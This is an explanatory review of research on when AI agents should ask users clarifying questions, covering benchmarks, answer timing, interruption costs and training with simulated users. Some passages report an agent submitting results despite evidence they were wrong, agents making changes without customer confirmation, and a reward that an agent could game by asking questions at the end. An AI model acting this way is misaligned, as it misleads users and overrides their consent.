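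HiL-Bench, the benchmark by Trinh and colleagues, has 300 tasks, half database questions and half programming problems. Experts planted three to five gaps in each. Some gaps are missing facts, such as how full a school has to be to count as "overcrowded". Others are ambiguities, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which users would define differently. The rest are contradictions. In one task, the user requests statistics about northern California schools but names schools in the south. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague answers if the question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

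Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests without access to the databases, to find out how many gaps an agent could spot in advance. Its questions covered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. The difference was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. The researchers designed the gaps to surface during the work, so everyday requests would probably show a smaller difference. But an agent that had to ask all its questions before it started would do badly on tasks like the ones in this study.

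Even with full access, the models of spring 2026 did poorly. The first four that Trinh and colleagues tested completed 75 to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three tries when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24% when they had to ask for it. GPT-5.3 Codex asked about one question per database task and uncovered 14% of the gaps, while Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 and uncovered 61%. A judge model identified 20 failures on database tasks in which Opus had pursued the wrong objective or made something up. In eight, Opus submitted its result despite having clear evidence that it was wrong.

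Newer models do much better. In October 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 was at about 80% on the leaderboard that Scale Labs runs for Scale AI, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was at 67% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at 65%. Better guessing probably doesn't explain the rise, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never completed without the answers. But 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so some developers may have trained on them or on similar tasks.

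### How quickly an answer loses value

A late answer may force the agent to throw work away. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a May 2026 study by researchers at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, describes this with a quantity called commitment. For a missing piece of information $d$, the commitment $C_d(t)$ is the share of the agent's actions up to time $t$ that depend on $d$. The value of an answer at that time is at most

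$$\text{VOI}_d(t) \le \text{VOI}_d(0)\,\big(1 - C_d(t)\big).$$

Suppose knowing the type of quarter is worth 9 at the start, as in the earlier bank report example. If 25% of the agent's actions so far depend on its guess about the quarters, the answer is now worth at most 6.75.

The bound is more useful as a rough guide than as a formula. It assumes that the agent can't undo an action, which is true of sending an email to the bank but usually not of editing a spreadsheet. It also fails if every action depends on the goal, because the commitment would then be 1 after the first step and the user's answer would already be worthless. Measuring commitment as a share of the whole task would avoid this problem.

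The researchers expected answers about the goal to lose value quickly, because the goal shapes every later step. They expected answers about inputs, such as which file to use, to lose value gradually, because an agent can often find the right file itself.

To test this, they took 84 incomplete requests from the set that Pu and colleagues built and ran each one under seven conditions. The agent received the complete request in one condition and never got the missing information in another. In the other five, a message supplied the information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the task, with wording such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." Task length was the average number of actions that the same model needed with the complete request. The agents had no way to ask, so the timing didn't depend on whether they noticed that information was missing.

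GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were tested on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 only on MCP-Atlas. There were three attempts per condition and more than 6,000 runs in total. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
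| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Input, TheAgentCompany | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
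| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Timing had the clearest effect on MCP-Atlas tasks with missing goals. An answer 10% of the way through the task restored nearly all of the lost performance, one at 30% restored a quarter, and one at 70% restored none. But these tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the answer at 10% arrived after the first or second action. The result shows that an agent should settle the goal almost immediately in a short task, but not that an agent with a thousand actions ahead of it has to do so within the first hundred.

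The researchers conclude that answers about inputs keep their value longer, until about halfway through the task. The decline on MCP-Atlas is gentler, but the initial benefit was also smaller, and by 30% the advantage over no answer was only 0.03. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about inputs still helped at 90%, but so did answers about goals. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks took only one action with the complete request, so all five messages arrived at the same time, which makes the results on that benchmark vary less with timing.

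The abstract goes further and claims that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The study's results contradict this. For constraints on SWE-Bench Pro, an answer at 90% still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68. Of the 22 results for answers at 70% or 90%, across all the benchmarks and types of information, twelve are better than no answer, four are the same and six are worse. Most of the six are worse by only a few hundredths, which could be chance in groups this small. The paper's main text describes a benefit that shrinks steadily, with no sharp cut-off.

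Late answers can do some harm. In one office task, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands. They tried to rescale what they had already written, and some introduced rounding errors. In another task, the user wanted a CSV file, but the agents had assumed JSON. When the correction came halfway through, two of three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90% of the way through, all three had finished in the wrong format. Converting the file would have been easy, so some of the loss may come from agents handling late corrections badly, which training could improve.

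### Look first, then ask, then build

The injection experiment measured only the harm from waiting. The agents got the right information without having to work out what was missing, so they had nothing to gain from exploring first. In HiL-Bench, one model on database tasks could ask about only 11% of the gaps at the start, but 61% after exploring. At those rates, waiting would have to destroy about 82% of the answers' value before asking at the start became the better choice. The 82% is only an illustration, but it suggests that even a long delay could be worthwhile.

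An agent can also check in more than once, asking immediately about the gaps it can already see and later about those it finds as it works. Reading files and listing database tables commits it to very little, so it can explore for a while without making later answers less useful. In the report example, the agent could ask about fiscal quarters at once, open every subsidiary's accounts before building anything, and ask about the odd one before it adds up the totals.

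If the problem with the subsidiary turns up later anyway, the bound suggests that the agent can wait to ask while it works on sections that don't depend on the answer.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* estimates discarded work by counting any action before the answer that doesn't appear in runs with the complete request. On the office tasks, the share of such actions rose from zero when the answer came at 10% to 22% when it came at 90%. The researchers call this an upper bound, because some of those actions were useful exploration. For example, an agent that searches a database for the customer table takes steps that a fully informed agent would skip, but it may find the table without asking the user.

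### When agents stop in practice

The same researchers ran 300 sessions on office tasks in which the models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The prompt told all three that information might be missing and that they should use the tool to get it, so these rates don't show how often the models would ask without being told to. Newer models have since replaced all three.

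The researchers conclude that no model asked within the best window. But that window comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, and the sessions used office tasks, where the timing of an answer about the goal made no clear difference. Asking more also wasn't associated with a higher success rate. GPT-5.2 asked specific questions, such as whether to use fiscal or calendar data for the first quarter, but completed 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude.

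Data from deployed agents cover far more sessions but can't show what would have happened if the agent had asked at another time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about half a million sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and its questions rose faster with complexity than their interruptions. This pattern roughly matches the theory's recommendation, since harder tasks usually leave more to find out. But Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

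Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping on each side. The categories below are the most common ones and don't add up to 100%.

| Why Claude Code stopped | % | Why users interrupted it | % |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35 | To add missing technical context or corrections | 32 |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21 | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17 |
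| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 | They had enough help to continue alone | 7 |
| To request passwords or other access | 12 | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7 |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11 | To change the requirements | 5 |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague request. It most often stopped to offer the user several ways to proceed, which is also a way of asking what the user wants and usually requires the agent to have done some work first. Nearly a third of users' interruptions supplied context or corrections, and a well-timed check-in might have prevented some of them.

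People also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. An experienced user's silence is therefore weak evidence that the work is on course, because the user may not have looked yet.

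*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. The paper draws on almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to make their logs public, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on the agent's work in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that something had failed. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's finding, because an agent can ask rarely and still ask more often than users interrupt. Some of the pushback was also about bugs that no question would have prevented. The programmers were early adopters working in public, so other users may behave differently.

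When users see results quickly, a draft can serve as a check-in, so frequent corrections don't always mean the agent should have asked. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, found around four turns in a typical session and about ten actions after each prompt. Prompts from experts in the subject led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Experts give more precise instructions, which may let the agent go further before it needs more input.

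Timing matters most in the longest runs. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. *SWE-chat* reports almost an hour for the same measure. An agent that misreads the request in one of these turns can waste far more than 45 seconds of work. But these turns make up only a thousandth of the data, so averages over all turns are of little use for judging whether agents stop at the right moments in them.

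### What an interruption costs the user

The best time for an agent to ask a question may be a bad time to interrupt the person. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites two older studies of interruptions at work. Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey showed in 2004 that an interruption's effect on people's work depends on when it comes. Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke found in 2008 that interrupted work leads to "more speed and stress", as their title puts it. So a question that takes a manager ten seconds to answer may still affect their next half hour of work.

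Experiments with AI agents mostly charge a flat penalty per question. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, made the charge depend on the question. For the set of questions $Q$ in a session, the cost to the user is

$$A = \sum_{q \in Q} \big[1 + e(q) + w(q)\big],$$

where $e(q)$ runs from 0 for a question that is easy to read and answer to 1 for one that is very hard, and $w(q)$ runs from 0 for a question worth asking to 1 for a needless one. A judge model assigns both scores. "Calendar or fiscal?" might cost 1.1, while a rambling question about something in the shared folder might cost 2.5. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more.

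Zhang and colleagues tested recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, with simulated users. Eight models handled customer service, and five did a research task in which the agent searched documents for an answer while the user held back 2 to 20 clues. The table gives the average reward and cost, each on a scale of 0 to 100. The limit on questions ranged from one to three in customer service and from one to eight in research.

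| Method | Service: reward | Service: cost | Research: reward | Research: cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unlimited questions | 49.4 | 29.5 | 32.7 | 19.0 |
| Told to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 31.7 | 15.8 |
| Fixed limit | 44.7 | 13.7 | 29.6 | 16.0 |
| Fixed limit, with a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 | 28.7 | 15.1 |

In customer service, the limit on questions cut the cost by more than half and the reward by about a tenth. In research, an instruction to ask sparingly earned more reward than the limit at about the same cost. The simulated user revealed one clue per question, so an agent with a low limit often couldn't collect them all. A fixed number of questions therefore suits short, similar tasks better than long ones where nobody knows in advance how many details are missing.

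The review step also helps the agent avoid repeating questions in long tasks. The agent checks each proposed question against a record of everything the user has already answered. Without this record, the agent may ask again because an early answer is no longer in the recent conversation that the model works from.

Even this measure doesn't account for when the agent asks. A question carries the same penalty on the first action as on the fiftieth, and whether the user is waiting for it or in a meeting.

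### Training the moment to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on HiL-Bench tasks, and its questions and success rate both improved on tasks it hadn't seen. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other kind. This is good evidence that a model can learn to notice gaps during the work. But the reward didn't depend on when the model asked. Each question about a gap earned 0.3, each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1, and at the end the model earned a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about.

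These numbers strongly favour asking. Suppose a task has four gaps and the agent has one left to find. A question that hits it earns $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$, and a miss loses 0.1, so the agent should ask whenever

$$0.55\,p > 0.1\,(1 - p),$$

which means whenever it gives the question more than about a 15% chance of hitting the gap. The reward is the same if the agent asks before it writes any code or after it has written all of it. An agent could finish the whole task on wrong assumptions, ask its questions just before submitting, and still collect the full reward.

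Researchers have trained timing more directly in two other settings. *Quick Question* (2020) describes a system that learned a separate policy for each smartphone user. It used the user's current context to decide whether to send a short question, such as how long ago they last drank water. This is close to learning when a person can be interrupted. But the system had no task of its own that depended on the answers, so waiting didn't waste any work.

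*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) trains one AI agent to choose when to interrupt another. The method splits the speaker's message into pieces and treats the end of each piece as a possible point to interrupt. From each point, it simulates the rest of the conversation and records how well the task goes and how much communication it takes. The listening agent learns by comparing these results. Once trained, it decides after each piece whether to interrupt.

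A developer could apply the same method to long tasks. The training program would save the state of the quarterly report at several points, have the agent ask about the subsidiary at each one, and run every version to the end. The injection experiment already did something similar by inserting answers at five points. Eight rollouts from each of five points would add up to 40 runs per request, although each run would cover only the rest of the task.

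The reward would also have to include what changes with time. A simple version might be

$$R = S - \alpha W - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\beta_k + A_k).$$

$S$ is the value of the final result, $W$ is the number of actions the agent had to discard, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each discarded action. The agent interrupts the user $K$ times. $A_k$ is the effort of answering the questions in interruption $k$, and $\beta_k$ is the disruption the interruption causes at that moment.

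Separating $\beta_k$ from $A_k$ gives the agent a reason to save up questions. If the penalty is 2 for each interruption and 1 for each answer, asking two questions separately adds up to 6, while asking them together adds up to 4. With a penalty of $\alpha = 0.1$ per discarded action, waiting to ask the first question until the second is ready lowers the total only if the agent discards fewer than 20 actions as a result. A flat penalty per question can't teach the agent to group questions, because the total is the same whether it asks them separately or together.

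The disruption is the hardest part to reproduce in training. Like most user simulators, HiL-Bench's simulated colleague is always available and replies at once. An agent trained with such users has no reason to learn that a question asked at six in the evening may hold up the work until morning, when the same question at five would have been answered.

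## Do skills learned with simulated users carry over to people?

Simulated users are available instantly, unlike people, and most are also more patient, clearer and better informed. Developers train with them anyway because training requires a very large number of conversations.

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small training run of 7,680 conversations. At each of 120 steps, the model attempts eight tasks eight times each. If each conversation took five minutes, people would need 640 hours to complete them all. GRPO, the training algorithm, compares attempts at the same request, so someone would have to make that request eight times without learning from the earlier attempts. The model's weights also change after every step, so recorded conversations soon stop showing how people would respond to the current model.

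### What an easy user teaches

An agent learns whatever earns reward with the users it trains on. If simulated users never lose patience and questions carry no penalty, asking ten questions earns as much reward as asking two. If they know every answer, the agent never learns that a real user may not, such as a finance employee who doesn't know when the fiscal year starts. If they are always clear, the agent has little reason to check that it has understood them.

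Bao and colleagues observed something like this last problem in agents that handle orders for a simulated shop. The reward depends only on whether the shop's database ends up correct. When the customer's "yes" to a proposed change didn't reach the untrained model, it asked again 74% of the time and made the change anyway 18% of the time. After training with customers who communicated clearly, it made the change anyway 78% of the time. Those customers presumably almost always agreed, so waiting for confirmation didn't increase the reward.

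### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. A language model normally plays the customer, but in this study people took the role, with three conversations per task. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

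People were much terser and less polite than simulated users. About 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. Simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once. People were more likely to complain when something went wrong, while simulators often politely tried another approach. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

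The researchers combined six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover how users communicate, share information, seek clarification and react to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the users' ratings of it. For each behaviour, if $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ the human rate, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

GPT-4o's score for short messages is therefore $100 \times 2/30$, or about 7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the whole index, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

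In a small test with GPT-5-mini, adding a description of the differences to the simulator's prompt made some behaviours more human but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6.

The behaviour scores compare average rates, so a simulator could do well on them by playing the same average customer every time. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole range of behaviour. The researchers gave 24 simulators the goals behind real chatbot conversations about coding and writing. A language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers then scored how differently the two kinds of user were spread across the groups, with 0 meaning no difference.

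Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest simulators, differed from real users by 0.246 and 0.466. On coding, it rarely simulated terse, commanding users and too often simulated friendly ones who often said thanks. Choosing at random between Gemini and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the difference slightly, to 0.226 and 0.459. Larger models weren't reliably closer to real users.

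### Which assistants people preferred

These differences matter for training only if they make the resulting assistant worse. To test this, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators, keeping the reward and the training algorithm the same. One simulator was a language model told to act as a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that people had sent to chatbots.

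In the user study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. On each turn they saw replies from two assistants and chose one.

| Comparison | Wins for the first assistant (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained with role-playing simulator vs original | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs original | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned vs role-playing simulator | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

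Training with the role-playing simulator did not detectably benefit people, although a test with the same simulator would have suggested a large benefit. When that simulator was the user, training raised the score that judge models gave the assistant from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, close to the 88.7 of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. When the fine-tuned simulator was the user, the two trained assistants scored 72.9 and 82.5, respectively.

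Suh and colleagues made the role-playing simulator more realistic by giving it real opening messages and personalities such as "impatient", which helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real requests, the resulting assistant beat the original assistant 61% of the time, up from 55% with the simplest role-playing simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68% of the time, and 75% when that simulator was a larger model. Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator brought no significant gain.

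This is the most direct evidence here that the choice of simulator affects real users. But people chose the reply they preferred, so the study doesn't show whether the assistants asked better questions. On the benchmark, the two simulators made no significant difference to coding or maths, where a good answer depends less on the user's taste.

Fine-tuning on human messages doesn't guarantee a good simulator for other work, either. UserLM-8B, which was fine-tuned on similar chats, scored only 62.0 on the index by Zhou and colleagues. They suspect that such models struggle to follow the complicated instructions for playing a customer. Someone training an agent for finance departments may need conversations from those departments.

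### When part of the answer goes missing

One remedy is to train agents with less helpful users. Bao and colleagues tested a version of this in October 2026. They left the simulated user unchanged but replaced some sentences in its replies with the word "inaudible" before the agent saw them, without telling the simulator that anything was missing. Each sentence after the opening message had a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced. If a customer explained what they wanted to return, then gave the order number and the card for the refund, the agent might not see the order number.

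This method keeps the user's goal and knowledge the same, whereas a prompt to "be vague" might change them. The table gives the percentage of tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model completed in the shop section of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and in ToolWOZ, where agents book restaurants, hotels and trains.

| Users in training | τ²-bench, clear | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, clear | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
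|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Clear | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% masked | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% masked | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| Mixture of 0, 20 and 40% | 51.0 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 77.8 |
| Rising from 0 to 40% | 52.9 | 42.2 | 86.5 | 75.4 |

On τ²-bench, the policy trained with clear users lost 12.7 percentage points when 40% of sentences were masked. The policy trained with 40% masking lost about 8, but only because it did worse with clear users. With masked users, it scored 2 points below the policy trained with clear ones. Some training mixtures appear better, by about 2 points on τ²-bench and 3 on ToolWOZ. But three training runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points, so these gains could easily be noise.

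Asking more questions didn't help much either. On ToolWOZ, the researchers added a prompt warning the agent that replies might be incomplete and telling it to ask the customer to repeat them. The agent then asked five times as often after a masked reply. With 40% masking, success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the model trained with clear users, but both changes were within the noise.

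To find out what would help, Bao and colleagues copied 150 conversations at points where the masking seemed to have removed something important, and continued each copy in several ways. Restoring the lost reply raised the average reward by 11 points. Asking once for a repeat recovered 41% of that gain, while asking every time something was masked recovered only 12%. A later check found errors in the labels for 45 conversations. In the other 105, asking once recovered 25% of the gain.

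Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent didn't know which requirement of the task was still open, so its problem wasn't simply that it asked too few questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because telling the agent which booking details were missing recovered only 14% of the gain. On τ²-bench, the trained agent already asked in 76% of cases where masking removed something like an order number, and 94% of those gaps closed. The researchers estimate that these lost identifiers account for only about one point of the 12.7-point loss.

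### Comparing turns from similar situations

Bao and colleagues propose a remedy called STAGPO, which changes how training assigns credit. Before each action, the agent writes a note, hidden from the user, that records what the task needs from the user, what is still missing, and what the agent has tried so far. A program reduces the note to a short key: the type of task, the next step, which details the agent has, and the result of its last tool call. The key can show that the agent has the booking date, for example, but not the date itself, so a Friday booking and a Saturday booking can have the same key.

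When turns from at least three of a task's eight rollouts have the same key, STAGPO compares what happened after them. For turn $t$ of a rollout with $T$ turns and a final reward of $R$, it calculates $G_t = 0.95^{\,T-t} R$, which is higher when success comes sooner. The advantage of the turn is then

$$A_t = A_{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{G_t - \bar{G}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average for the matching turns and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the task's rewards. The method limits the second term to between −3 and 3.

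Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, so $\sigma$ is 0.5. In three of the eight, the agent reaches a point where it has found a restaurant but doesn't know the day. In two of these, it asks, and completes the booking four turns later in one and eight turns later in the other. In the third, it guesses the day and fails.

| What the agent does | $G_t$ | GRPO advantage | STAGPO advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
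| Asks, succeeds 4 turns later | 0.81 | +1 | +1.64 |
| Asks, succeeds 8 turns later | 0.66 | +1 | +1.34 |
| Guesses, fails | 0 | −1 | −1.99 |

Training now compares asking with guessing from the same position. A good question still gets a low score if the rollout later fails for some other reason, because the question's $G_t$ is then 0.

With 40% of sentences masked in both training and testing, a 2-billion-parameter model reached 76.8% on ToolWOZ with STAGPO and 72.0% with GRPO. But only the STAGPO model had first learned to imitate 33 of its own successful conversations. Separate runs measured the effect of this imitation step.

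| Method | Without imitation (%) | With imitation (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 72.0 | 62.5 |
| STAGPO | 67.1 | 76.8 |

STAGPO was therefore better only with the imitation stage. That stage may have made notes more similar across rollouts, giving STAGPO more turns to compare. A model that wrote the notes but was trained with ordinary GRPO scored 60.1%, so writing the notes wasn't enough by itself. On τ²-bench, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% with STAGPO and 39.6% with GRPO when both used the imitation stage.

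A STAGPO model trained only with clear users scored 72.9% with masked users on ToolWOZ, about the same as a GRPO model trained with masked users. With the larger model, STAGPO scored 80.8% after training with clear users and 81.5% after training with masked ones. Better credit assignment thus produced much of the improvement that the researchers had hoped to get by training with less informative users.

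The method is harder to apply to open-ended work because its designers choose what goes into the key for each domain, much as the designers of telephone systems chose their slots. The experiment was also easier than real life in one respect, because the agent could tell from the word "inaudible" that something was missing, while a person who forgets to mention the fiscal year gives no such sign.

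### Training the simulator as well

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2026) trained a user simulator in three stages. The simulator first learned to predict people's next messages in real conversations. It then learned from a dataset in which people had also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's reply. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for simulating people well, including 13 awkward behaviours such as withholding criteria, gradually changing requirements and not cooperating with clarifying questions. The reward also depended on whether the behaviour was natural, well timed and consistent with the task.

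The researchers then froze the simulator and used it to train agents, following the set-up of UserRL. They compared these agents with others trained the same way but with GPT-5.5 as the user. The tests covered eight environments, including three in which the agents hadn't trained. Across nine simulated users that neither group had trained with, the agents trained with MIMESIS scored 29.54 on average, and those trained with GPT-5.5 scored 26.10. The MIMESIS agents did better with all nine, by 1.46 to 4.55 points.

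MIMESIS writes a private thought before each message, and Phan and colleagues also used these thoughts for training. After a conversation, a coach model reads the thought and the simulated user's next message, then writes a note on how the agent's reply could have been better. Training reinforces the parts of the reply to which the agent would have assigned a higher probability if it had been given the note. The finished agent works without the notes. This training raised the average from 29.54 to 31.09.

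These results suggest that agents trained with a more realistic simulator can learn skills that work with unfamiliar users. But all nine test users were language models, and Suh and colleagues' work shows why a result with people would be more convincing.

Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent completes 63.6% of τ-bench tasks when people play the customer and 82 to 84% when one of three leading models does. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with people, but using GPT-5.2. If the figure comes from their study, part of the difference may reflect a stronger agent rather than easier customers.

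### Better simulators or real users?

There are good reasons to think the gap is an engineering problem. People preferred assistants trained with simulators that had been fine-tuned on human messages, and a larger fine-tuned simulator did better still on the benchmark. Imperfect simulators can help too. The 76-person photograph study and the user study of COLLABLLM both found benefits for real people after training with prompted simulators. In the photograph study, though, participants could see the answers, which made them unusually similar to a well-informed simulator.

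The argument for a lasting limit is that a simulator can reproduce only what its designers know or its data contains. The chats that Suh and colleagues used for fine-tuning date from April 2023 to May 2024 and involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If those models rarely asked clarifying questions, the chats contain few examples of how people answer them. An agent that learns to ask often would then put the simulator in situations that its data barely covers. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes. Developers could collect conversations with the new agent, but they would have to do so again whenever its behaviour changed much.

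People's annoyance is especially hard to simulate. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated interactions more favourably than the people who took part in them did. An agent trained with a judge model that is equally lenient about questions would learn to ask too many.

The evidence so far suggests that skills learned with simulated users can carry over to people, but that developers will keep needing real users. Simulators can supply the thousands of attempts that training requires, while people provide the data that keeps the simulators realistic and check the finished agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar division for testing, in which researchers compare agents broadly with simulators and then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. A useful next experiment would let people try the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with their largest fine-tuned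 simulator, because it did best with the judge models but wasn't included in the user study.

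## Can asking be rewarded when the user has not settled the goal?

Most environments that train agents to ask questions start from a complete specification, delete parts of it, and reward the agent for recovering them. Pranav M R and colleagues did this with descriptions of photographs. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains assistants for open-ended research, gives its simulated user a ready-made list of intents. When the assistant asks a question, the simulator finds the matching intent and phrases it as a natural reply.

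This assumes that the user starts with a complete goal, as does an assistance game, where the goal is fixed before the first turn. The assumption is reasonable for a finance manager who wants fiscal quarters and forgot to say so. But someone who wants a good essay may not know what would make it good until they have read a bad draft, so a question asked at the start may have nothing to recover.

### An essay with no settled tone

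*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal. It feels wrong to the user, who can't say why and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what type of unique tone, but the user isn't sure. The assistant then writes a very emotional version, which is too much, and a milder one, which is too distant. Several turns later, the user realises they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

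The clarifying question was sensible but failed because the user had no answer yet. Both later drafts were wrong too, but they gave the user something to compare. A training environment could reward the agent for reaching the right tone only if someone had written that tone down before the conversation began.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists have long studied how people form preferences. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews evidence that people often construct a preference while someone is asking them about it. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of the experiments in a Las Vegas casino, with pairs of bets such as these:

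- The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. People chose each about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Slovic's explanation is that people pay more attention to the amount of money at stake when they name a price, and give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose.

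Economists doubted this result. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit it, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated the reversals only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

An agent therefore can't assume that an answer reports a preference the user already had. A user might favor one opening when asked "Which opening do you prefer?" and another when asked "How would you rate each opening out of ten?" Slovic applies this mainly to complex and unfamiliar choices. It doesn't apply to facts that someone can look up, such as when a company's fiscal year starts.

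Philosophers have criticised fixed utility functions on other grounds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that those reasons and values sometimes don't settle a choice. Someone at severe risk of poverty in a democracy might have to choose between staying and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may have no preference between the two options and still not consider them equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

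The essay writer could have the same problem, since they may have to choose between being honest about a relative and sparing that relative's feelings. A value-of-information calculation needs a number for how much the writer values each version, and the writer may not have one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as giving each option a range of values, which would let a system recognise a hard choice and raise it with the user.

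*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) criticises every approach that optimises towards a fixed formal object, including assistance games, which assume that the person has a utility function to estimate. Spizzirri thinks a specification becomes a trap when it stops updating from the process it governs, but accepts that a fixed one is often adequate for a bounded task that someone monitors. By that standard, a fixed reward is adequate for the quarterly report, but the essay needs one that can change as the writer does.

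### Simulating a goal that forms gradually

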